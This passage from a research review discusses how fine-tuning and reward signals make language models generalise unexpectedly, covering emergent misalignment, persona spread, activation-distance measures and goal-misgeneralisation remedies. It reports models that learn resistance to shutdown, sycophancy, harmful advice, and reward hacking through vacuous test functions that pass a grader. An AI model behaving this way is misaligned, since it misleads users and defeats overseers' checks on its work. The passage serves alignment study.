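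They then showed some of these sets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each set would cause. After excluding four people who missed an obvious case, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. The researchers named a behaviour that the data did cause in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets caused several of the behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, partly because it often chose "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets caused. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

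These figures probably understate how well people would predict the effects of ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess. Developers still encounter the problem in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that training on a business-skills dataset made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets using one small model, but 72% of the datasets they found had the same side effect on all five other models they tried. They conclude that the effects are largely properties of the data. This fits the second view, but the six models came from only two families and had all learned from large amounts of human text, so a shared inductive bias is just as plausible. The effects that were hardest to predict also depended more on the model. Only 53% of the datasets that every automated judge got wrong affected all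 five models, compared with 84% of those that every judge got right.

### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unplanned case in released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later investigation traced many of these mentions to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

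During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. Yet as creature words became more common in answers given under that instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it.

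Mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality and still be much rarer without it. For example, they might double from 10% to 20% of Nerdy answers and from 0.1% to 0.2% of other answers. The model still distinguished between the personalities, but training on one of them affected the others.

The reward for the Nerdy personality was misspecified, because it encouraged mentions of goblins, which nobody had intended. The reward did not apply outside that personality, so the habit spread there through generalisation. This second failure resembles goal misgeneralisation, although a verbal tic is not really a goal.

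Repetition in the training data makes the later history harder to interpret. OpenAI suggests that answers containing creature words went back into the data for further training, which made the words more common. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of these words, so it could have learned the habit by imitating those examples.

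The initial spread supports the third view. The same weights produce every personality, so a training step that makes "goblin" more likely in one will tend to make it more likely in another. A user would see a nerdy joke and a plain answer as different situations, but what the model learns in one will tend to carry over to the other unless training pushes it to treat them differently.

### How much depends on length and format?

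In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that superficial properties of the data explain some reported findings. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky answers again. They measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

The first stage caused emergent misalignment, as in earlier studies. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

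The title is broader than the finding. Answer length explains much of the apparent cure, but not why the risky advice misaligned the model in the first place. Rao and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out emergent misalignment. The results do show that a model can respond to a difference the experimenters had not noticed, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents did with colour channels.

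Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which can be predicted from the training data without assuming that the model has acquired an evil character. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then tested the models on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, choosing prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

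Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training prompts in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for "evilness". Prompts closer to the training data received more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. The distances barely predicted the scores of the original models' answers (−0.07).

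This relationship is impressive, but it is less precise than −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the pattern. How open-ended the prompts were could also explain the result for the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a recommendation, tended to be closer to the training data, and they leave more room for a harmful reply.

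They tested the effect of format by rewriting datasets without changing the content. They turned the question about music into a request for a function called `preferred_music_style()`, and the answer into code that returned the sentence about recorder solos. They also turned insecure code into conversational advice. These changes reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Format clearly matters, but changing it may also change what an example conveys. For instance, wrong advice about donating blood sounds reckless when an assistant gives it to a worried person, but the same error in a function could look like a bug.

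### Is there one general concept of misalignment?

Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets share a direction in their activations, which researchers can use to control the misaligned behaviour. Li and colleagues dispute how general this direction is. Format apparently mattered more than subject in a Qwen model, where the direction from bad medical advice was much closer to the one from unpopular tastes (a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical) than to the one from the same medical advice rewritten as code (0.46).

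They also tested whether removing one model's direction would reduce misalignment in another. Removing a medically misaligned model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%. The shared direction Soligo and colleagues found may therefore be common to datasets in similar formats, and need not represent misalignment in general.

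Li and colleagues' case against an evil persona is weaker. They compared fine-tuned models with models simply told to be evil. Only the fine-tuned models were consistently more evil on prompts near the training data than on other prompts. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning makes the model adopt an evil persona for every question. But the model could have acquired such a persona and still adopt it more readily when a prompt resembles the training data.

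Adding a few random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a question could also greatly change the average evilness of the answers, with a typical spread of 51 to 74 points between additions. Distance from the training data did not reliably predict which additions would do this. If a model applied a stable concept of harm to the meaning of each question, meaningless additions should have mattered much less.

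### A line shared by several models

How far a trait spreads is more regular than these examples suggest. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with many different settings and compared how often the models showed a trait in the domain they were trained on and in other domains. The two traits were unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

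For each pair of domains, the two rates lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here *p*_in is the rate in the training domain, *p*_out is the rate in the other domain, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β and intercept α depend on the pair of domains. As an invented example, let α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe cooking advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the cooking rate would rise to 54%.

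Roughly the same line fitted all five models, even though Falcon Mamba has a quite different architecture from the others. In the 14 pairs of domains in Mukherjee and colleagues' main results, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Predicting a new model's results from those of the other four was harder. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and unsafe advice spread from sport to medicine much less in OLMo-3-7B than in the other models.

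A common line helps to explain why some remedies seem to work. Training for less time may reduce misaligned behaviour elsewhere, but mostly because the model has learned less of the trait, which moves it down the same line. Limiting the complexity of the weight changes, or penalising large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13 in the model where the researchers tested this most closely.

The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for advice on home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Training the last layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. But sycophancy was about as common outside the training domain as inside it, whichever layers they trained, so the models treated flattering someone about a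 legal question and about a financial one as nearly the same thing.

The shared lines suggest that the relationship between two domains does not depend much on a model's architecture. That favours the second view if the domains really are related to that degree, though shared training text is again a possible cause. Training different layers on the same examples changed the spread of unsafe advice, which favours the third view.

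### Separating a concept from a surface artefact

Researchers would have to vary harmfulness and surface features independently to tell whether a model had learned a general concept of harm or a surface artefact. They could write harmful and harmless answers to the same questions, each as both advice and code. They would match the lengths, train a separate model on each of the four sets, and test every model on unrelated questions in both formats.

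If a model had learned a general concept, harmful training in either format should produce misaligned answers in both. If the model were responding to a surface resemblance, misaligned answers should appear mainly when the test format matched the training format. Harmless training should not produce misaligned answers in either format, and if it did, the cause would be the format or the fine-tuning itself.

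People who don't know the purpose of the study should also rate how harmful each version seems, in case putting bad advice into code makes it look like a mistake. The researchers would need several training runs per set, since Ye and colleagues found that some side effects disappeared when they repeated the fine-tuning. They would also have to check that a model had not just become worse at answering questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides suitable measurements. It compares models trained on harmful data with models trained on matched harmless data across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and reports their capability, coherence and refusals separately.

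The existing results suggest a mixture, since changing the format removed about half of the effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. The four-way comparison would show how much of the remaining effect comes from harmful content, and whether it extends to questions that differ from the training data in both subject and format.

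## Do distances inside a network predict how it will extrapolate?

Training a separate model on every combination of content and format is slow, and it shows how far a behaviour spreads only after it has spread. Examining the network's activations beforehand would be quicker. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this might work, since their fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts whose activations lay closer to those of the training data. Distances between activations are also less open to the charge of circularity than Brown and Young's *SS*ᵀ, because researchers can calculate them without observing the trained model's choices.

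### What the distances measure

At each layer, a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin. The usual way to compare two such arrows, *u* and *v*, is by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad d(u,v)=1-\cos(u,v)$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, and cosine distance is one minus that. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. A direction is a vector with its length ignored. Researchers often find the direction for a property by averaging the activations for inputs that have it and subtracting the average for inputs that lack it. A subspace contains every point you can reach by combining a few directions, just as you can reach any point on a tabletop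 by moving along and across it.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, where the first responds to yellow and the second to the shape of a line. Someone then multiplies the second number by 4:

| Object | Original activations | Distance from yellow line | Rescaled activations | Distance from yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 4) | 0 |
| Yellow gem | (2, 0) | 0.11 | (2, 0) | 0.55 |
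| Red line | (0, 1) | 0.55 | (0, 4) | 0.11 |

After the rescaling, the nearest object to the yellow line is the red line instead of the gem, but the network's behaviour need not change. Suppose that before the rescaling, the next layer adds the first number to 8 times the second, which gives 10 for the yellow line, 2 for the gem and 8 for the red line. After the rescaling, a next layer that adds the first number to twice the second gives the same outputs. In both cases, the red line's output is closer to the yellow line's than the gem's output is.

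A researcher who measures distances inside a network therefore still has to answer Goodman's question, "similar in what respect?", by choosing what to measure and how. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,600 vectors in a model with 36 layers. The researcher has to decide which layer to use, whether to take the last token's vector or an average over all the tokens, and how to calculate distance.

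Showing that distances correlate with behaviour, predict it or cause it takes different evidence in each case. Distances correlate with behaviour if the two vary together across the cases examined. They predict it if a rule fitted to some cases also works on others. Neither result shows that the distances cause the behaviour, since something else, such as the wording of a prompt, could affect both. To show that, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes.

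### Distance from the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines why some behaviours stay in the context where a model learned them while others spread, as the goblins did in ChatGPT. The contexts were system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. With no system prompt, a model adopts a default persona, usually a helpful assistant. The paper proposes that this persona also influences the model's behaviour in every other context. If so, training in a context close to the default would change something all contexts share, whereas training in a distant context would change something local.

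An initial experiment suggested that a model's default behaviour is hard to override. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and its acceptance rate in that setting rose from 0% to 100%. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of harmful requests, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

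The main experiment used 15 training contexts, including a plain helpful assistant, a playful mentor and an angel. In each context, it trained a separate model on each of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests but not the hidden ones. Doing this with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B produced 120 fine-tuned models.

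Before fine-tuning, they calculated a persona vector for each context, an activation vector that represents the character the model adopts there. To do this, they placed the context's system prompt before each of 10,000 passages of web text and averaged the activations at the last input token. They then measured the cosine distance between each context's vector and the default context's, averaged over a band of middle layers.

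After fine-tuning, they measured how narrowly each behaviour had generalised by subtracting its average rate in other contexts from its rate in the training context. For example, if a model trained as an angel mentions goblins in 60% of its answers as an angel and an average of 10% in other contexts, the behaviour's narrowness is 50 percentage points.

The further a context lay from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour generalised. The average correlation over the four behaviours was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract calls this a correlation with similarity, but the results concern distance.) The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme contexts may account for part of the relationship.

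Although the distances were measured first, this is a correlation rather than a tested prediction, and it rests on only 15 contexts for each model and behaviour. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to judge which contexts will give narrower generalisation than others, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread. They justified their choice of layers partly by an experiment on a model that had already learned to cheat on coding tests, so the measurement was not fully independent of the behaviour.

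Narrowness also has a weakness, because a low figure can mean either that a behaviour spread widely or that the model hardly learned it. Rates of 95% and 90% give a narrowness of 5 points, as do rates of 10% and 5%.

### Changing the activations and the training

Zhao and colleagues next looked for the tokens on which the learned behaviours depended. They used activation patching, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network, and replaced some of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's activations on the same input. If a behaviour became rarer, it depended on what fine-tuning had changed in the replaced activations. They patched either the tokens up to the start of the user's message, including the system prompt, or the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every context.

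In models that mentioned goblins mainly in their training context, patching activations at the system prompt greatly reduced the mentions, while patching those at the opening of the reply did little. The model trained as a helpful assistant, which generalised broadly, showed the opposite pattern. In a helpful-assistant model trained to cheat on coding tests, patching the opening of the reply at a single layer reduced cheating from 72% to 46%. These results are causal evidence of where each model's behaviour depends on its activations, but the link between that location and how narrowly a model generalises is a correlation across models.

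They then tried to change how far a behaviour would spread. In one experiment, they trained models to mention goblins in the default context before training them to agree with wrong answers in other contexts. The narrowness of the agreement fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, and the goblin training also moved those other contexts closer to the default.

A more direct experiment used responses to ordinary web text. In a first stage, the researchers trained the model, while it had the playful mentor's system prompt, to respond as it would in the default context or as some other persona. They then trained one of three behaviours under the mentor's prompt. As a control, they trained the model to respond as an amnesiac when it had the prompt for an unrelated persona, an "echo" of extinct societies. The last three columns show the narrowness of each behaviour in points:

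| First stage | Mentor's distance from default | Goblins | Agreeing with wrong answers | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor responds as default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor responds as amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor responds as angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor responds as competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
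| Echo responds as amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default gave the smallest distance and the broadest generalisation for all three behaviours. This is good evidence that making a model respond as usual in a context causes later training in that context to generalise more broadly. It is weaker evidence that distance itself is responsible, because the first stage changed the model's responses as well as its activations.

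The other rows also don't fit a simple effect of distance neatly. The mentor trained to respond as a competitor ended up further from the default than the one trained to respond as an angel, but goblins spread more widely from it. The unrelated training with the echo barely changed the mentor's distance but reduced the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers by 9.1 points. That is nearly half the reduction from matching the default, so some of that effect may come from extra training of any kind.

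### A penalty for changing the default

If undesired behaviours spread through the default persona, protecting that persona should contain them. Zhao and colleagues therefore penalised changes to the model's responses in the default context, a method they call persona-preserving regularisation. Soligo and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep bad advice within medicine, but theirs protected a set of subjects instead of a context.

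The penalty worked well when the training data demonstrated the behaviour directly. Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins when acting as a helpful assistant. Without the penalty, it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers in that context and 39.4% elsewhere. With the penalty, the figures were 61.0% and 4.5%. Applying the penalty only in the default context was enough to protect a range of other contexts.

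They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader ran a test function that the model could define for itself, so a function that tested nothing earned the same reward as a correct solution. After ordinary training, the model exploited this loophole in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts. Some cheating remained under a fifth prompt, which described the loophole and invited the model to use it.

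The model still became better at programming. It solved 42.7% to 45.1% of the problems, compared with 37.3% to 43.3% before training, and did about as well as after ordinary reinforcement learning. A standard penalty, which discourages changes in the training context itself, also removed the cheating, but with it most of the improvement.

This result usefully shows that the penalty has a causal effect, but it is little evidence about whether distances predict generalisation, because the penalty never uses a distance. The penalty also eliminated cheating in the training context, whereas in the goblin experiment it left the trained behaviour intact there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a model in reinforcement learning has to come across an exploit before the reward can reinforce it, and the penalty makes that less likely. If so, the penalty kept the model from learning to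 cheat, so there was no learned cheating to keep from spreading to other contexts.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues compared individual questions rather than whole contexts, which Zhao and colleagues compared. Their models were fine-tuned on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice, and afterwards gave much more harmful answers to some questions than to others. The researchers measured how far each question's activations from before fine-tuning extended along 150 random directions, then fitted a linear rule that used those measurements to predict a harmlessness score for the later answers.

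The rule accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. It worked about as well with activations from the pre-trained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so part of the pattern comes from pre-training.

The rule makes genuine predictions, but a developer could not use it to foresee the effects of a new dataset, because fitting it requires scores from a model already fine-tuned on that dataset. The rule may also reflect a simple property of the questions, such as how much room they leave for a harmful answer.

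Zhang and colleagues also compared the training prompts with the test questions. They found the directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most and asked how much of each test question's activation lay in the subspace of those directions:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert \hat a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

Here *a* is the test question's activation, measured from the average training prompt, and *â* is the part of it inside the subspace. If the subspace were the horizontal axis and *a* were (3, 4), the overlap would be 3/5.

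Fine-tuning changes the activations that a prompt produces. For questions with more overlap, the change was more like the changes for the training prompts. How strong this relationship looks depends on where one measures it. The table shows how much of the variation a fitted curve explained, using 128 directions:

| Layer | Last token of the prompt | Average over the prompt's tokens |
|---|---|---|
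| 32 | 84% | 25% |
| 64 (the last) | 26% | 18% |

Random directions explained at most 9%, so the training prompts clearly provide some information. But for the same three combinations of model and data, the relationship looks weak if measured only at the last layer and strong if measured only at layer 32 and the last token. The result is also a correlation between two things inside the network, so it does not show that questions with more overlap receive more harmful answers.

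### Perpendicular directions with similar effects

The best causal evidence in this area comes from interventions on directions in a model's activations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Ed Turner and Anna Soligo fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, which caused emergent misalignment. They subtracted the model's average activations during acceptable answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations of the original, aligned model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned.

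Removing one such direction throughout the network reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1% in a smaller version of the medical fine-tuning. Removing the same direction from a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. This is strong evidence that the two advice models relied on something in common, although Li and colleagues later found that this kind of transfer can fail between advice and code.

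The angles between directions did not predict these effects well. Turner and Soligo also fine-tuned a model in a way that could only add multiples of one vector at one layer. This was enough to cause emergent misalignment, even though the vector was almost perpendicular to the direction they had found by averaging (their cosine similarity was only 0.04). Someone comparing the two by cosine would conclude that they were unrelated.

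Part of the explanation is that the small overlap has a large effect. With a cosine similarity of 0.04, only 4% of the vector's length lies along the other direction, yet removing that component reduced misalignment by 30%. The effects of the two directions also seem to converge in later layers. When Turner and Soligo added each direction to the original model, the resulting changes in those layers had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42, well above the level for random vectors.

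Directions with a small angle between them can also have different effects. Turner and Soligo calculated separate directions from misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance, which had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction. Yet adding the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist, while adding the general direction did not. These experiments show that directions can cause behaviour, but not that anyone could have foreseen it, because the researchers had to find each direction in a model that was already misaligned.

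### How arbitrary is cosine similarity?

The rescaled example at the start may look contrived, but a similar freedom exists in real systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that give every user and every item, such as a film, a vector. The predicted interest of a user in a film is the product of their vectors, coordinate by coordinate, added up. If *A* contains the user vectors and *B* the item vectors, then for any diagonal matrix *D* with no zeros on its diagonal,

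$$AB^{T}=(AD)(D^{-1}B^{T})$$

so one can stretch the coordinates of one set and shrink those of the other without changing a single prediction. Under one common training objective, all of these solutions score equally well, but they give different cosine similarities between items. In an extreme case, one solution makes every film completely dissimilar to every other film, while another that makes the same predictions does not.

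A different objective removes this freedom by penalising large user vectors and large item vectors separately. Steck and colleagues point out that the resulting similarities are unique but not necessarily the best. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the idea on small trained networks. He stretched and rotated the activations in an image classifier and altered the next layer to compensate. The network's predictions stayed the same, but with a strong enough stretch, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the images. He suggests first whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The distances are then the same however the coordinates were stretched. But whitening is still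 a choice about how to measure distance, and it gives every direction equal weight, including those the network hardly uses.

Replying to Steck and colleagues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the fault lies in how people train the vectors. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching a coordinate generally breaks that rule, so the freedom to rescale coordinates disappears. His proof overlooks a special case. Items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0. Stretching the first coordinate and shrinking the second can move them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which keeps their length at 1 but raises their similarity to 0.5. Such exceptions are unlikely in a large and varied set of items, so his conclusion is sound in practice.

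However, the reply gives little reassurance about language models, because Bouhsine accepts that the problem remains in deep networks and whenever someone normalises vectors only after training, as they do when taking the cosine of a persona vector. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, that cosine similarity in BERT, an older language model, understates how similar common words are compared with people's judgements.

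This criticism doesn't refute the correlations that Zhao and colleagues found. They compared 15 contexts inside the same network, so any odd scaling applied to all of them. The particular scales that training produced may also carry information about how the network learns, even though other scales would have given the same outputs. But the criticism does mean that a distance such as 0.0221 has no fixed meaning outside the model that produced it.

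### Features that take up more room than others

Even without any rescaling, distances can fail to reflect something that a network computes accurately. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both with perfect accuracy on new lists, and the two features were equally important to the task.

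The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases*, a later paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), gives the figures as over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. If each feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount, two inputs that differ only in the easy feature will be about three times (the square root of 10) as far apart as two that differ only in the hard one. Someone reading the distances would think the network relied mostly on the single digit.

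An intervention showed that this would be a mistake. By pushing the activations along either feature's direction, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two values lay closer together.

The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks that computed two hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features.

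Several things besides difficulty affected how much of the variation in the activations a feature explained. A feature explained more if it was common in the training data or if the network learned it early. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easy one. In images of single objects, a plain vision network represented colour most strongly, while a ResNet represented shape most strongly, even though both found colour easiest to learn. So the strength of a feature in the activations is not a reliable sign of how easily the network learned it.

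Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, to illustrate how little a system's internal activity can tell us about its function. The computer gets the right answer, but its intermediate results look unrelated to the numbers they encode, so distances between those results would reveal nothing about the calculation.

Yet how much of a network's representation a feature takes up can affect what the network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that already computed both an easy feature and a harder one, and trained new classifiers on their activations, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

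The yellow line and its two neighbours show how this can happen. Suppose someone freezes that layer and trains a new linear output on top of it, starting from zero weights, with the yellow line as the only example and 1 as the target. With the original activations, gradient descent ends at the weights (0.4, 0.2), which give 0.8 for the yellow gem and 0.2 for the red line. With the rescaled activations, it ends at (0.1, 0.2), which give 0.2 for the gem and 0.8 for the red line. The two networks behaved identically before this training, but the new output responds more strongly to the gem in the first network and to the red line in the second.

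Distances can therefore help predict how a network will generalise from further training, even when they are a poor guide to what it does now. Zhao et al. and Li et al. both used them this way, measuring activations before fine-tuning. In an agent that has stopped learning, like the one in CoinRun, there is no further training for distances to influence. To find out what such an agent responds to, it is safer to patch its activations and see whether its next move changes.

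## Can a designer make a model use the intended similarity?

Patching a network's activations can show which feature it uses, but does not change how it was trained. To make a model use the intended feature, a designer has to add something the original training lacked. This could be new cases, new judgements about cases, a better internal representation to start from, or a limit on what the model can learn.

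### New cases

The simplest remedy is to train on levels where the candidate goals earn different rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000) was enough to make a large difference, and that larger shares helped more.

But some tasks need more than 2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes experiments in which agents trained in mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner. Ordinary training produced agents that headed for the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

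Training can fail to correct an agent's wrong goal when the cases that would expose it are rare. Suppose the most an agent can earn in any maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a proportion α of the mazes. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within α of the best possible. Real training finds only an approximately optimal policy, say one within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can count as fully trained. The paper's first theorem makes this precise, but it proves only that such an agent is possible. Which agent training produces depends on inductive bias.

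The proposed remedy is to judge a policy by its worst levels instead of its average. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is how far its expected return *V* falls short of the best that any policy could achieve there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

For example, suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and that an agent heading for the corner earns 0 in those and 1 in the rest. Its average return is 0.99, which looks excellent, but its regret in each of the unusual mazes is 1. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

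$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

Here Λ is a distribution over levels. A second algorithm, the adversary, chooses Λ to maximise the agent's regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the agent's regret by supplying more mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

A second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best possible return on every distribution over the same levels. If policies can observe which level they are in, some policy achieves the best possible return in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare the level was in training.

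The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests task. The share of levels that separated the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%. One type of adversary replayed the levels where it estimated the agent's regret to be highest, and another also made small random edits to those levels. In the corner mazes, both types worked when the cheese had been moved in 1% of mazes, while ordinary training failed at that share. The strongest version edited levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked well in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

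Designers can rarely calculate the best possible return, so a more realistic version estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever earned in a level. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. Agents were unlikely to earn a high return by chance in the levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low to reveal the agent's failures.

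The designer does not have to specify that the corner is a false goal, because the reward already defines the intended similarity: the model is rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it is. But the reward must also be correct in unusual levels, and the adversary must be able to produce them. In the main experiments, the adversary's edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals, so it could not help when training contained no such levels. When edits of that kind were allowed, the editing adversary could prevent the failure even without such levels in the original training set. If CoinRun's programmer never made the coin's position adjustable, the adversary could not produce levels with the coin in a different place.

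### New judgements

A designer may have examples of new situations but no reward for them. Armstrong and colleagues tried to address this by learning more than one possible reward. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without reward and saved images from its first 50 time steps. An algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave high scores for being at the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

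A person then looked at an image typical of each candidate and picked the coin. The agent was trained briefly again, on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent maximised the average of the two candidates, it got the coin in 65.42%. Averaging would be less useful in the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, because both objects would earn the same reward.

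The comparison somewhat favours the new agent, because it practised on levels with moved coins and the standard agent did not. Practice alone would not explain why it went back for a coin that the standard agent ignored, but it could account for part of the gain. A fairer test would give a second agent the same practice and reward it for reaching the end. The researchers' company owns the algorithm and has not published it, so outsiders can't check how it found the right two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues cite a published method with a similar aim, DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs and penalises shared information between them on unlabelled data.

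Here the person supplies the intended similarity, and only has to recognise it in a picture. This works only if the intended goal is among the candidates and the pictures distinguish it from the alternatives. A picture of the character touching a coin at the end wall would not have helped, because it fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the person with a language model. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Two-thirds of the way through, they paused training, showed GPT-4 Turbo some of the agent's routes, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the answer included the problem that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.

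The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and asked GPT-4 which of two routes was better, for 1,800 pairs. They fitted a reward *R* to its answers, so that the probability of preferring route ω₁ to route ω₂ was

$$P(\omega_1\succ\omega_2)=\frac{e^{R(\omega_1)}}{e^{R(\omega_1)}+e^{R(\omega_2)}}$$

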